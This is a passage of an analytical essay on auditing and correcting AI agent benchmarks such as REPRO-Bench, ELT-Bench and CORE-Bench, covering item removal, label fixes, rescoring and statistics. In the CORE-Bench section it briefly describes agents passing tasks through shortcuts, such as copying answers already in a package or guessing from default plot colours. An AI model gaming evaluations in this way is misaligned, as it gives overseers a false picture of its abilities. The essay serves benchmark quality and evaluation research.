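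Hu and colleagues propose an extension with several versions of the same paper's task, using deliberately faulty or corrected code. This would produce a better set because the benchmark's makers would know exactly where each planted error is and which results it changes. They could plant one error in the script for a listed table and another in an unrelated script, and see whether the agent treats them differently. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, since the original authors missed the real ones when they wrote and checked the code.

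## Removing items that cannot be judged

Some listed items have no corresponding material in the reproduction package, so neither an agent nor an auditor can compare them with the paper. Item removal takes them off the list.

### The test for REPRO-Bench-S

Zhang and colleagues removed an item if they could not link it to any script, intermediate file or derivable output in the package. For example, a table that no script prints still stays on the list if the package contains a saved file with its numbers, or a dataset from which they can be calculated in a simple step such as taking averages.

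The word "derivable" needs a limit, because a capable agent with the raw data and the paper's description of its methods could write new code for almost any table, and the rule would then remove almost nothing. But Hu and colleagues designed REPRO-Bench to test whether the authors' own scripts give the published results. A sensible limit is to call a number derivable only if the agent can compute it from the package without having to choose an analysis. This would include the average of a named variable but exclude a regression whose control variables the agent has to guess.

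Instances 7, 15, 83, 85, 86 and 106 lost items under this test, but all six kept their labels. The appendix to PaperRepro lists only the instance numbers, not the papers or the removed items. Comparing the item lists in the two versions of the benchmark would show which items were removed, but not where the reviewers had looked for them.

### When removal hides a finding

An item with no code behind it is odd, because the lists are supposed to contain only results that the reproducers reproduced. There are several ways it could have got there, and they call for different corrections:

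| Why nothing in the package produces the item | Where the evidence is | Best correction |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator listed the wrong table | The report covers a different table | Replace the item, or remove it |
| The reproducers wrote the missing code themselves | The report describes their code | Remove the item and record the gap |
| The authors never released the code, and the reproducers could not produce the table | The report describes the failure | Keep the item and count it in the label |
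| The package has lost a file since the report | An older version has the file | Restore the older version |

Zhang and colleagues call the removed items "extra", which suggests that the annotators made mistakes. Their test can't establish this because it covers only the package, and in most of these cases the evidence is in the reproduction report.

Removal does the most harm when the authors never released the code for a main result. For example, a paper on job training might list three tables. Table 2 describes the sample, Table 3 checks that the two groups were similar at the start, and Table 4 gives the effect on wages. The package has code only for Tables 2 and 3. If the auditor removes Table 4, the paper can get a score of 4, meaning that its major findings are fully reproducible, even though nobody can reproduce its main finding. An agent that noticed the missing code would get no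 credit for it.

I think an item should stay if it is one of the paper's main results and the reproducers could not produce it either. A journal editor who used an agent to check submissions would want to hear about Table 4 before anything else. There is still a case for removing it, because a score of 1 would suggest someone had tested the wage effect and failed to get it. If it stays, the instructions have to tell agents how to score missing code, as they should for missing data.

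### Checking the label again

The auditor has to recheck the label after each removal. A correct 4 remains correct, but a lower score does so only if the problem behind it affects at least one remaining item. There was nothing to recheck if all six instances were 4s, but if any had a lower score, readers need to know which remaining item justifies it.

Removing items can make a label less informative even if its value stays the same. A 4 that used to cover five tables and now covers two is weaker evidence about the paper. When the score is the share of results that are reproducible, removing items can change the score itself. A paper with four reproducible claims out of five scores 0.8, which becomes 1.0 if the auditor drops the fifth claim.

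### ELT-Bench-Verified

In a larger audit, of a benchmark called ELT-Bench (ELT stands for extract, load and transform), more evidence supports the removals. In each of the benchmark's 100 tasks, an agent copies data from databases, files and other sources into a cloud warehouse, then writes queries in SQL, the standard database language, to turn the data into specified tables, called data models. The benchmark has 203 data models with 2,494 columns in all, and a data model passes only if every column matches the reference answer.

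In the original study, SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 3.5 passed two data models. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) reran the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, and it passed 46. They then investigated why the rest failed. In 81 tasks, the agent had produced tables that did not fully match, with 660 mismatched columns in total.

For each of these tasks, they gave another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, the task description, the source data, the reference answers and the failed SQL. For each reference column, the agent guessed how the values had been calculated, wrote SQL to do that, ran it on the source data and compared the result with the reference row by row. It found SQL whose output matched every row for 630 columns. Comparing this SQL with the failed version showed where the two differed.

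A data engineer then read all the analyses and gave each column a cause:

| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | 442 | None |
| The scoring program rejected an equivalent answer | 156 | Repair the scoring program |
| The description was ambiguous | 32 | None |
| No reasonable reading gives the reference values | 30 | Remove the column |

At least one of the 81 tasks' columns had a fault in the benchmark itself in 67 cases, or 82.7%.

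Three annotators independently sorted a random 50 of the columns to test whether others would classify them the same way. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two people, was 0.85 for whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault and 0.755 for the full set of 14 categories. This is good agreement, but the annotators worked from the model's analyses, so it shows that people sort a given diagnosis consistently and provides little evidence of whether the diagnosis was right.

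### The 30 removed columns

One of the 30 columns should contain a 1 for every post by "the most influential user" of a website. The reference marks 56 of 91,966 posts, all by two users who have a reputation score of 995 and rank about 306th, but not those by a user with a score above 87,000. The model tried defining influence by reputation, posts, badges, profile views and upvotes, and none of these reproduced the reference values.

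Selecting users with a reputation of 995 does match every row, but no agent could infer that rule from the description. The test is therefore whether a *reasonable* reading matches, which takes judgement. High match rates can also mislead. The five standard readings match between 98.07% and 99.74% of the rows, but a column of zeros would match 99.94%.

The model also proposed new reference values for the 30 columns. Before accepting any, Zanoli and colleagues asked three data engineers to write their own SQL for all 30, without showing them the old or proposed values. On average, two engineers produced the same column 57.8% of the time. At least two engineers agreed on 24 columns, and their shared answer matched the model's on only 10 of those. Zanoli and colleagues concluded that new values would be no more reliable than the old ones and removed all 30 columns.

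This was a good check, and other auditors should copy it before relabelling anything difficult. But the average doesn't show how agreement varied between columns. Comparing three engineers' answers in pairs across 30 columns gives 90 comparisons, of which 52 were agreements. A unanimous column contributes three agreements and a two-to-one split contributes one, so the engineers must have been unanimous on 14 columns, split two-to-one on 10 and all different on 6. Relabelling the 14 looks defensible, since three people reached the same answer separately. Still, removing all 30 columns lost little, as they were 1.2% of the total and every data model kept at least one column.

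### Keeping ambiguous columns

Zanoli and colleagues left the 32 ambiguous columns alone, arguing that agents should be able to handle unclear requests. One column asks how many matches a football team won "in the 2010 season". Seasons span two calendar years, so this could mean 2009/10 or 2010/11. The agent used the first and the reference used the second, and their answers matched for only about 40% of the teams.

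Real requests are often vague, so a realistic benchmark should include some vague ones. But a person who received this request could ask which season it meant or state an assumption, while the agent had to pick a season and the scoring program accepted only one. If the source data or the other columns favour 2010/11, the column tests whether the agent looked for that evidence, and an auditor should keep the task. If they don't, the agent has to guess, and the auditor should either clarify the description or accept both answers.

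Ambiguity is also hard to distinguish from a scoring fault, as Zanoli and colleagues acknowledge. Another column asks for a country's "GNP growth rate". The agent gave 0.0441 for Aruba where the reference has 4.41, and all 178 values differed by exactly a factor of 100. They treated this as a scoring fault and repaired it, although the description is also ambiguous. The distinction seems right to me because the two growth rates express the same fact, unlike the two football seasons.

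### What the corrections did to the score

Zanoli and colleagues repaired the scoring program so that it accepts equivalent ways of writing true and false, percentages, missing values and rounded numbers, and ignores row order where the task doesn't specify one. They then measured each correction separately:

| Version of the benchmark | Data models passed, out of 203 |
|---|---|
| Original | 46 (22.7%) |
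| 30 columns removed | 50 (24.6%) |
| Scoring repaired | 61 (30.0%) |
| Both | 66 (32.5%) |

Most of the improvement comes from regrading, and the evidence for it is strong. Three engineers reviewed 20 columns that only the repaired scoring program accepts, without knowing either program's results. By majority vote, they judged all 20 equivalent to the reference.

The same engineers also checked 15 columns that both programs reject and judged 7 of them equivalent, although the audit had blamed the agent for nearly all the columns in that group. The sample is small and the engineers may have been lenient, but 66 could still be too low.

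The score of a second agent, which has a different design, rose from 41 data models to 66. This suggests that the corrections weren't tailored to SWE-Agent's output, but the evidence is limited because both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may behave alike in many ways.

### Why removing failures can't lower the score

Removing the 30 columns could not have lowered SWE-Agent's score, whatever the engineers found, because SWE-Agent had missed all of them. A data model that already passed had no missed columns to remove, so it still passes. A data model that failed now passes if the removal eliminated all its mismatches, and otherwise still fails. The repaired scoring program could not lower the score either, because it accepts everything the old one did and more.

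Like any audit that covers only disagreements, this one leaves in place the faults that helped the agent. The three engineers checked 15 of the 1,572 columns that SWE-Agent had matched and confirmed that its values were equivalent to the reference, but they didn't check whether the reference itself was right. Few of the matched columns can be as strange as the "most influential user" column, since an agent would be unlikely to match such a column by chance. More likely, the agent and the person who wrote the reference sometimes made the same ordinary mistake. Incorrect table joins account for 157 of the agent's 442 errors, and a reference could easily contain one too. Working out the SQL behind a random sample of matched columns would show how common these shared mistakes are.

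Deleting whole tasks has a similar effect because it shrinks the denominator. Suppose an auditor deletes 20 data models that SWE-Agent failed. SWE-Agent's score rises from 46 out of 203 (22.7%) to 46 out of 183 (25.1%) with no new correct answers. If another agent also passed 46, but 10 of those were among the deleted models, its score falls to 36 out of 183 (19.7%), and two agents that were tied are now more than five points apart.

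### When a whole instance has to go

In REPRO-Bench, a whole instance has to be removed if no listed item passes the test and the benchmark has no agreed score for missing material. It also has to be removed if the evidence fits several scores equally well and the benchmark can accept only one.

A dead data link justifies removing an item only after other remedies have failed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and found faults in 28. In 12 of those, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. They removed the dependency where they could and otherwise kept it at a specific version. An auditor of REPRO-Bench could likewise store a copy of the data, if the licence allows, or ask the reproducers for theirs.

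A task that every agent fails may simply be hard, so universal failure is not a reason to delete it. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) recommends finding out why agents fail and then keeping, repairing or excluding the task. If the records don't show the cause, the benchmark's owners should report the task as unresolved.

### What deletion does to difficulty

Faulty tasks are often hard, so deleting them tends to make a benchmark easier. Of the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 19 were hard, 7 medium and 2 easy. Buchanan and colleagues repaired them instead of deleting them. Pass rates on five tasks then rose from at most 15% to above 50%, which made those tasks useful for telling agents apart. Repair can also lower an agent's accuracy, which deleting tasks it failed cannot do. Some tests became stricter, and the two weakest of 19 agents lost accuracy.

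Wang and colleagues found that excluding the tasks their auditing tool had flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some of that rise is deserved, because no agent should lose points on an impossible task. But across five benchmarks they also tried excluding tasks with only minor faults, which they define as faults a competent developer can overcome. When they checked 30 minor findings by hand, only 63% were fully correct. Such a broad filter is useful for testing how sensitive a ranking is, but applying it permanently would delete many fair tasks.

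REPRO-Bench could lose a lot this way. Zhang and colleagues graded each instance by how hard its package is to run. The hardest level has 48 instances, with unclear instructions, more than four files to edit, or outputs that are difficult to match to the listed items. An auditor who couldn't get these packages to work might be tempted to delete them. In the extreme case, where all 48 went, the change would look like this:

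| | All 112 instances | Without the hardest 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers labelled 2 | 30 | 12 |
| Papers labelled 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Accuracy of always answering 4 | 45.5% | 57.8% |
| PaperRepro's accuracy | 50.9% | 64.1% |

PaperRepro would gain 13 points without any change to its answers, and the benchmark would have almost no items left for testing the middle scores.

Before deleting doubtful instances, an auditor should compare the mix of labels, programming languages and difficulty levels with and without them. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) suggests giving every task a difficulty score and reporting results separately for each quarter of the range. Readers can then see whether an agent's overall score rose because it did better on hard tasks or because hard tasks were removed.

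### Keeping removed tasks on a list

Auditors should keep a public list of the items they remove, with the reason for each. Some reasons are temporary, since an archive may restore a dataset or an author may upload the missing script. Others may be wrong, and readers can challenge a removal only if the list records what the auditor looked for. A reason such as "no code for Table 4; the reproducers could not produce it either" also preserves the finding that removal would otherwise hide.

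Alizadeh and colleagues give examples of this for their own benchmark. They left out a question about how age relates to cheating in online surveys because three runs of the same code gave 0.43, 0.40 and 0.41. A reader who would accept a tolerance of 0.03 can put the question back. For the six REPRO-Bench instances, the equivalent would be a line for each removed item that names it, lists the files the reviewers searched and quotes the relevant passage from the reproduction report.

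## Rescoring agents after the labels change

Correcting labels makes the published scores out of date. Rescoring the stored answers against the corrected labels shows the effect of the corrections alone. Rerunning the agents mixes that effect with everything else that has changed since the first run, and with random variation, because an agent seldom works through a task the same way twice.

*UTBoost* (2025) added stricter tests to SWE-bench, repaired the program that reads the test results, and recalculated the leaderboards from patches that agents had already submitted. On SWE-bench Verified, seven patches from Amazon's Q Developer agent and three from an agent called devlo turned out to be wrong. Q Developer's score fell from 55.0% (275 of 500 tasks) to 53.6% (268), and devlo's fell from 54.2% (271) to the same score.

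The results for REPRO-Bench-S are harder to follow. Zhang and colleagues published new percentages but don't say whether they rescored or reran each agent.

### The scores before and after

The counts in this table are the published percentages multiplied by 112. The last row shows what an agent would get by answering 4 every time.

| Agent | REPRO-Bench | REPRO-Bench-S | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
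| PaperRepro | 50 (44.6%) | 57 (50.9%) | +7 |
| CORE-Agent | 24 (21.4%) | 26 (23.2%) | +2 |
| AutoGPT | 23 (20.5%) | 24 (21.4%) | +1 |
| SWE-Agent | 12 (10.7%) | 13 (11.6%) | +1 |
| Always answering 4 | 48 (42.9%) | 51 (45.5%) | +3 |

The constant answer gains three instances because REPRO-Bench-S has three more papers labelled 4. PaperRepro gains seven, so its lead over the constant answer grows by only four, from two instances to six. The other three agents score about half as much as the constant answer, or less, on both versions of the benchmark.

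Zhang and colleagues write that the higher scores better reflect what the systems can do. Better labels should make scores more accurate whether they rise or fall, so a rise is not evidence that the corrections are right. Some corrections lower scores substantially. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) examined 4,320 stored runs of a customer-service benchmark. The benchmark's reward program had left the reference solution in the database, and a separate scoring program then read that solution instead of the agent's work. Replaying the recorded actions on a clean database lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent ranked first.

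Riehl reports a higher accuracy on REPRO-Bench, 60.7% across the 112 papers, for ARA, which assesses a paper without running its code. This can't be the share of exact matches, because Riehl also reports an average error of 1.19 points. With 68 exact matches, the other 44 answers could each be off by at most three points, so the average error across all papers could be at most 1.18. One common alternative treats each of the four possible scores as a separate yes/no question and averages the four accuracies. By that definition, 60.7% corresponds to only 24 exact matches, the same number as CORE-Agent. The figure doesn't belong in the table until someone publishes ARA's individual answers.

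### Seven changed labels and seven gains

If Zhang and colleagues rescored PaperRepro's stored answers, each changed label could add at most one correct answer. In that case, its answers must have differed from all seven old labels and matched all seven new ones.

The seven instances were not a random sample, because PaperRepro's disagreements with the labels had prompted the audit. In a random sample, matching all seven would be surprising. PaperRepro matches about half of all the labels, so it would match seven in a row less than 1% of the time. The label totals also imply that at least one of the seven became a 3, and PaperRepro identified only about one in nine of the papers labelled 3.

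Corrections often take some points away from a model as well. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), corrected image labels turned 26% of one model's original errors into successes and 13% of its original successes into errors. The model originally had more successes than errors, so the two effects nearly cancelled, and its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

A correction can be legitimate even when nearly all the score changes go in one direction. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) corrected a benchmark in which models calculate tax bills. On one line of the tax form, the filer must enter zero if a subtraction gives zero or less, but the program that calculated the reference answers omitted this step. Restoring it changed 27 of the 300 answers. When Xiao and Cai rescored the stored responses of three models, 61 responses changed from wrong to right and one changed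 from right to wrong. That one response contained mistakes that happened to cancel out and give the old, incorrect answer.

Readers can accept a correction that produces 61 gains and one loss because they can check it against a line printed on the form, whichever model it helps. PaperRepro's seven gains would be equally convincing if each new label came with a supporting passage from the reproduction report or a file from the package.

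If Zhang and colleagues reran PaperRepro instead, the match between seven changes and seven gains means much less. PaperRepro could have gained on some relabelled instances, gained or lost on the six instances with shorter item lists, and changed its answers on the remaining 99 by chance. Readers can't tell from the totals which of these happened.

### What else changed for the older agents

For the older agents, something besides the labels must have changed. An answer is valid if the agent saves a score in the required form, which has nothing to do with the label. Yet the number of valid answers rose for all three:

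| Agent | Valid answers, REPRO-Bench | Valid answers, REPRO-Bench-S |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 68 (60.7%) | 71 (63.4%) |
| CORE-Agent | 52 (46.4%) | 55 (49.1%) |
| SWE-Agent | 22 (19.6%) | 24 (21.4%) |

PaperRepro gave a valid answer on all 112 instances both times, so its rate couldn't reveal a rerun.

Zhang and colleagues most likely ran the older agents again, on either the whole benchmark or the six instances with shorter lists. They may instead have estimated the new results from Hu and colleagues' published breakdown of answers. They say they left out REPRO-Agent partly because its paper lacks the score distribution needed for such an estimate. Applying the old breakdown to the new label counts could change the rate of valid answers. But every new percentage for these agents corresponds to a whole number of papers, which would be unlikely for an estimate unless someone had rounded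 it.

If the agents did run again, gains of one or two instances would be too small to interpret. Suppose an agent has about a 50% chance of getting each of 30 instances right, independently, and always gives the same answer on the rest. The difference between its scores on two runs would have a standard deviation of about four instances, even with no label changes.

Results for each instance would resolve this. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compares 16 agents on the original and corrected versions of a benchmark in which agents write database queries. Four agents did worse on the corrected version. The researchers then counted the examples where an agent's result had changed and recorded whether the annotation for each example had been corrected. If the annotation was unchanged, the result must have changed for another reason. The same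 check on REPRO-Bench-S would require separate results for the 7 relabelled instances, the 6 with shorter lists and the 99 that stayed the same.

### How executability rose without a new success

Zhang and colleagues also report *executability*, the share of papers labelled 2, 3 or 4 that the agent also scored 2, 3 or 4. They reason that an agent that gives one of these scores has probably managed to run the package.

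PaperRepro's executability rose from 65.2% (60 of 92 papers) to 66.7% (60 of 90). The number of successes stayed the same, but two fewer papers counted towards the rate because the number labelled 1 had risen by two. SWE-Agent's rate rose in the same way, from 15 of 92 to 15 of 90.

It is reasonable to leave out papers with missing data, since no agent could run them, but the higher rate gives no new information about the agent. The measure is also a weak test of whether an agent ran anything, because an agent that always answers 4 scores 100% on both versions without opening a file.

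Zhang and colleagues seem more likely to have rescored PaperRepro's stored answers than to have rerun it, because its number of successes stayed at 60. PaperRepro had given a 1 to both of the papers with missing material that prompted the audit. If these are the two papers whose labels became 1, they used to count as failures and now don't count at all, so rescoring would leave the 60 successes unchanged. A rerun could also give 60, but only by coincidence.

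Changing the denominator can affect scores much more. Xiao and Cai examined ConditionalQA, a benchmark of questions about policy documents. Its official scoring program skips any question with a missing answer. Google's Gemma 4 31B was run on 285 questions, but 53 answers were missing, and it scored 58.0% on the other 232. Counting the missing answers as zero lowered its score to 47.2%. Xiao and Cai say that anyone who excludes cases must report the number of cases before and after the exclusion. Reporting both numbers would also have made PaperRepro's change easy to see.

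### Two attempts at each paper

PaperRepro's scores also benefit from the rule that an instance counts as correct if either of two runs matches the label. The older agents appear to have had only one attempt.

A second attempt greatly raises the score an agent could get by luck. Random guessing gets 25% with one attempt, but two independent guesses get 1 − (3/4)², or 43.8%, just below PaperRepro's original 44.6%. An agent that answered 4 on every first attempt and 2 on every second would match 84 of the original labels, or 75.0%.

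PaperRepro's two runs were presumably much more alike than two random guesses, so the rule probably helped it less, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate how much less. The two runs' average accuracy on the original labels could be anywhere from 22.3%, if they never succeeded on the same paper, to 44.6%, if they succeeded on exactly the same papers.

The rule is unlikely to explain PaperRepro's whole lead over the older agents. On average, a second attempt can at most double an agent's number of correct answers. CORE-Agent got 26 correct on REPRO-Bench-S, so a second attempt would raise its expected score to at most 52, still below PaperRepro's 57. But the gap could be much smaller than the published one if the same rule applied to both agents.

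The label determines which of the two answers the rule keeps, so correcting a label can change which answer counts. Suppose an instance has a label of 2, and PaperRepro answers 2 on the first run and 4 on the second. The rule keeps the 2. If the label later changes to 4, someone who saved only the 2 will mark the instance wrong, while someone who saved both answers can reapply the rule and mark it right. Rescoring a two-run result therefore requires both answers. The rule also lets an agent that contradicts itself be correct both before and after the correction, which is impossible for an agent that gives the same answer twice. The accuracy of each run would be a better main score, with the best-of-two figure as an extra.

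### How much the differences mean

The 112 papers are a small sample of the papers that an agent might have to check. These 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson method, show how much uncertainty that creates:

| Agent | Accuracy on REPRO-Bench-S | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| PaperRepro | 50.9% | 41.8% to 60.0% |
| CORE-Agent | 23.2% | 16.4% to 31.8% |
| AutoGPT | 21.4% | 14.8% to 29.9% |
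| SWE-Agent | 11.6% | 6.9% to 18.9% |

The intervals don't cover errors that remain in the labels or the advantage of a second attempt.

PaperRepro's interval on the original labels, 35.8% to 53.9%, overlaps its new one. That doesn't mean that the change may be zero, because both scores come from the same papers. For two sets of answers to the same papers, a paired comparison is better. It uses only the papers on which exactly one of the two is right. If one agent alone is right on *b* papers and the other alone on *c*, the difference in accuracy over *n* papers is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

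√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

PaperRepro and the constant answer can be compared this way. On the original benchmark, PaperRepro correctly gave a 4 to 27 of the 48 papers labelled 4 and missed the other 21, so *c* is 21. It was also right on 23 papers with other labels, so *b* is 23. If its seven gains on REPRO-Bench-S come from rescoring, *b* and *c* become 27 and 21 (or 26 and 20, if one of the old labels was a 4). Either way, PaperRepro leads by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +17. The interval includes zero, so the results don't establish that PaperRepro would beat the constant answer on other papers with a similar mix of labels.

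Its lead over CORE-Agent is much more secure. Nobody has published which papers both agents got right, but the most cautious assumption is that there were none, which gives *b* = 57 and *c* = 26. Even then, leaving aside the question of the second attempt, the lower end of the interval is about 13 points.

Smaller experiments are more sensitive to wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of PaperRepro on 30 random instances, and the full system got 13 right. It got 12 without the tool that extracts tables and figures from the paper, and 8 without the tool that lets it view images directly. On average, 30 random instances would include about two of the seven whose labels changed. Two labels could erase or reverse the difference between 13 and 12, but not the difference between 13 and 8, so the stored answers from these tests are worth rescoring too.

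### Results by difficulty

Zhang and colleagues also report PaperRepro's accuracy at each of their three difficulty levels. At Level 1, the documentation clearly explains how to produce each item, and the agent only has to fix file paths, in at most two files. Level 2 allows edits to up to four files, but still has fairly clear instructions and easily identified outputs. Level 3 contains everything harder.

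| Level | Instances | PaperRepro | Always answering 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 28 | 21 (75.0%) | 17 (60.7%) |
| 2 (medium) | 36 | 20 (55.6%) | 20 (55.6%) |
| 3 (hard) | 48 | 16 (33.3%) | 14 (29.2%) |

PaperRepro's accuracy falls steeply on harder packages, but so does the accuracy of the constant answer, which doesn't run anything. Harder packages have fewer 4s, and PaperRepro recognises 4s better than 2s or 3s. At Level 2, PaperRepro does no better than the constant answer. At Level 3, always answering 2 would match 18 labels, two more than PaperRepro.

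Executability gives better evidence that PaperRepro has more trouble running the harder packages. It falls from 19 of 22 at Level 1 to 23 of 30 at Level 2 and 18 of 38 at Level 3. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 all count as successes, so a change in the share of 4s doesn't by itself lower this measure. The drop supports Zhang and colleagues' view that running the code is the main obstacle on hard packages.

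The groups are small, so accuracy at Level 2 is hard to distinguish from accuracy at the other two levels. The 95% intervals are 57% to 87% at Level 1, 40% to 70% at Level 2 and 22% to 47% at Level 3. Zhang and colleagues give results by level only for the corrected labels, so readers can't tell at which levels PaperRepro gained its seven instances.

### The missing baseline

The strongest earlier agent, REPRO-Agent, has no score on REPRO-Bench-S. Zhang and colleagues could not run it because it was not public, and its paper doesn't include the answers needed to rescore it.

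REPRO-Agent matched 41 of the original labels. Because only seven labels changed, rescoring could move that count by at most seven in either direction, to between 34 (30.4%) and 48 (42.9%). PaperRepro's 57 is higher than even the top of that range, though the second attempt still makes the comparison uneven.

If REPRO-Agent's stored answers became available, they would need checking, because some may be dummy scores that the agent saved before starting work and never replaced. A changed label could match one of these scores, which should not count as a correct judgement.

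### A procedure for updating scores

An auditor can keep the effect of new labels separate from other changes by working in this order:

1. **Reproduce the old score.** Score the stored answers against the old labels and check that the result equals the published figure. This tests the scoring program before anything else changes. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, describes a newer scoring program that misread four stored files and rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools it needed. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program still printed them as normal results.
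2. **Change only the labels.** Score the same answers against the new labels. Report gains and losses separately, and do the same for a constant answer. If an agent had several attempts, score each one.
3. **Rerun the instances whose input changed.** In REPRO-Bench-S these are the six with shorter item lists. If the benchmark's owners also clarify the general instructions, every instance has a new input and every agent has to run again.
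4. **Run those instances with the old input too.** Use the same version of the agent and several runs of each, so that luck or an updated model doesn't look like an effect of the new list.

An auditor has to do the reruns because models' scores can move in different directions after a correction. In another experiment, Xiao and Cai gave three models questions about protecting property from creditors and supplied some intermediate amounts. When those amounts were corrected, Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 went from 50 to 68 correct answers out of 69, while Gemma 4 31B went from 65 to 64.

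At PaperRepro's average cost of $1.93 per instance, rerunning the six instances from REPRO-Bench-S once with each list would cost only about $23, and five runs with each list would cost about $116.

No instance in REPRO-Bench-S has both a new label and a shorter list, so the two effects can be added. If PaperRepro's published gain comes from rescoring, its report would show seven gains and no losses from the new labels, and a separate figure for the six shorter lists. For an older agent that can no longer be run, the auditor can report the label effect and the agent's accuracy on the 106 instances whose input stayed the same.

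## Keeping scores comparable across benchmark versions

Rescoring updates the results of agents whose answers were saved. Old and new scores then circulate under the same benchmark name, and readers compare them. CORE-Bench Hard, whose makers reproduced its papers themselves, shows how this can confuse readers. Between December 2025 and June 2026, its maintainers published scores of 77.8%, 95.5% and 89.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. None of these differences is evidence that the agent got better or worse.

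### How CORE-Bench scores an answer

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science, 45 of them for testing. At the Hard level, the agent gets a paper's code, data and README file. It has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as a model's accuracy on its test data. The agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly.

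The team ran each package three times to get the official answers. For numerical answers they used a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of the next run 95% of the time. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, print code for such an interval. With *n* runs, a mean of *x̄* and a standard deviation of *s*, it is

*x̄* ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*)

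where *t* is about 4.30 for three runs. If the runs give 0.71, 0.73 and 0.75, any answer from 0.63 to 0.83 is correct. That is generous, because three runs say little about how much a result varies.

Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions have answers that vary between runs, though. For the others *s* was zero, so the interval, which was wide for noisy results, shrank to a single point. If all three runs printed 0.873, an agent that reported 0.8730001 was marked wrong, and so was one that found the unrounded value 0.87296 in a log file. This strictness hardly mattered in 2024, when the best agent solved 21% of the Hard tasks and most failures were not caused by small numerical differences.

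### The regrading of December 2025

In late 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard. The model scored 78%, compared with 42% in CORE-Agent, and Carlini noticed that some of the remaining failures were grading errors. The benchmark's team checked the results and described them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

They read the agent's responses and regraded eight tasks as correct. In some, the agent had lost the point over tiny differences in how computers store decimals, and in others the question had more than one valid reading. They also removed a task because its code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works. Together, these changes raised the score to 95%.

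The reported counts don't quite match. The old score was 35 out of 45. Adding eight successes and removing one task would make it 43 out of 44, or 97.7%. But the team reports two remaining failures, and the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists 95.5%, which is 42 out of 44. Either the removed task was one of the 35 successes, or one of the eight regraded tasks had already been counted as correct. In both cases, regrading accounts for at least 15.6 points of the 17.7-point rise.

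The leaderboard shows both scores for this agent, which is good practice, but the 48 entries below it have only their old scores. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 is second at 62.2%. It is 15.6 points behind the leader's old score and 33 points behind its new score of 95.5%, but the larger gap may be misleading because Sonnet 4.5 may have lost points to the same grading errors. The team's manual regrading showed that the benchmark was nearly solved, but it did not produce a rule that a program could use to regrade the other entries.

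### Version 1.1

Nadgir and colleagues wrote such rules for CORE-Bench v1.1, which they released in June 2026. They first studied the best agents' logs using Docent, a tool that uses language models to check logs against a written rubric. The rubric compares the grade with judgements of whether the agent reproduced the paper properly and whether it did the right final calculation.

| Grade | Reproduction | Calculation | Likely explanation | Action |
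|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | Wrong | The agent copied the answer from a file already in the package | Remove the task |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | The agent guessed or copied the answer | Remove the task |
| Correct | Wrong | Right | The agent ran only the code it needed | None |
| Incorrect | Right | Right | The question, label or scoring is faulty | Edit the task or scoring |
| Incorrect | Right | Wrong | The agent made a mistake | None |
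| Incorrect | Wrong | Right | The agent reported its answer wrongly | None |
| Incorrect | Impossible | Impossible | Data or software is no longer available | Remove the task |

The rubric covers successes as well as failures, so the audit also included tasks where the agent's answer matched the label. It found 20 tasks with shortcuts. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default order of colours. An agent could answer another by counting rows in a spreadsheet, without running the paper's code. Successes were still checked less thoroughly than failures, because people read the logs of all failed tasks but only of those successes that the models had flagged.

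The audit also found errors in 15 tasks, four of which had shortcuts as well. Seven had scoring faults, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or faulty questions, and one had a wrong label, because the question asked for the highest value on an axis and the stored answer was the lowest. One wrong label in 45 tasks is a lower rate than REPRO-Bench's seven in 112. A lower rate is expected when a benchmark's makers run the code themselves, but the numbers are too small to prove much.

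Running the code doesn't guarantee a stable answer either. One task's script gave the same answer in all three original runs. After several agents failed the task without any apparent mistake, the team ran the script twice more and found that its answer varies. Another task's answer depends on whether the agent uses Python 3.6, as the original authors did, or Python 3.12 with newer libraries.

In total, 31 tasks had a problem. The team removed 16, edited 15 and added 10 new ones, which makes 45 − 16 + 10 = 39. They also changed the scoring program:

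- It accepts numbers that fall outside the interval by a tiny margin, about one part in 100,000.
- It accepts an unrounded result when the stored answer is rounded.
- It treats "True" and "False" the same whether the agent writes them as text or as logical values, which affected one task.
- It accepts more than one answer in five tasks. In one of these, a plot shows the same statistic unrounded in its title and rounded in its legend.

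All four changes make the program accept more answers, so they can't lower a score, but removing tasks with shortcuts can. On v1.1, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code solved 35 of the 39 tasks, or 89.7%.

### What moved the three scores

| | From 77.8% to 95.5% | From 95.5% to 89.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | No change reported | One found wrong |
| Scoring | Eight tasks regraded by hand | Four new rules in the program |
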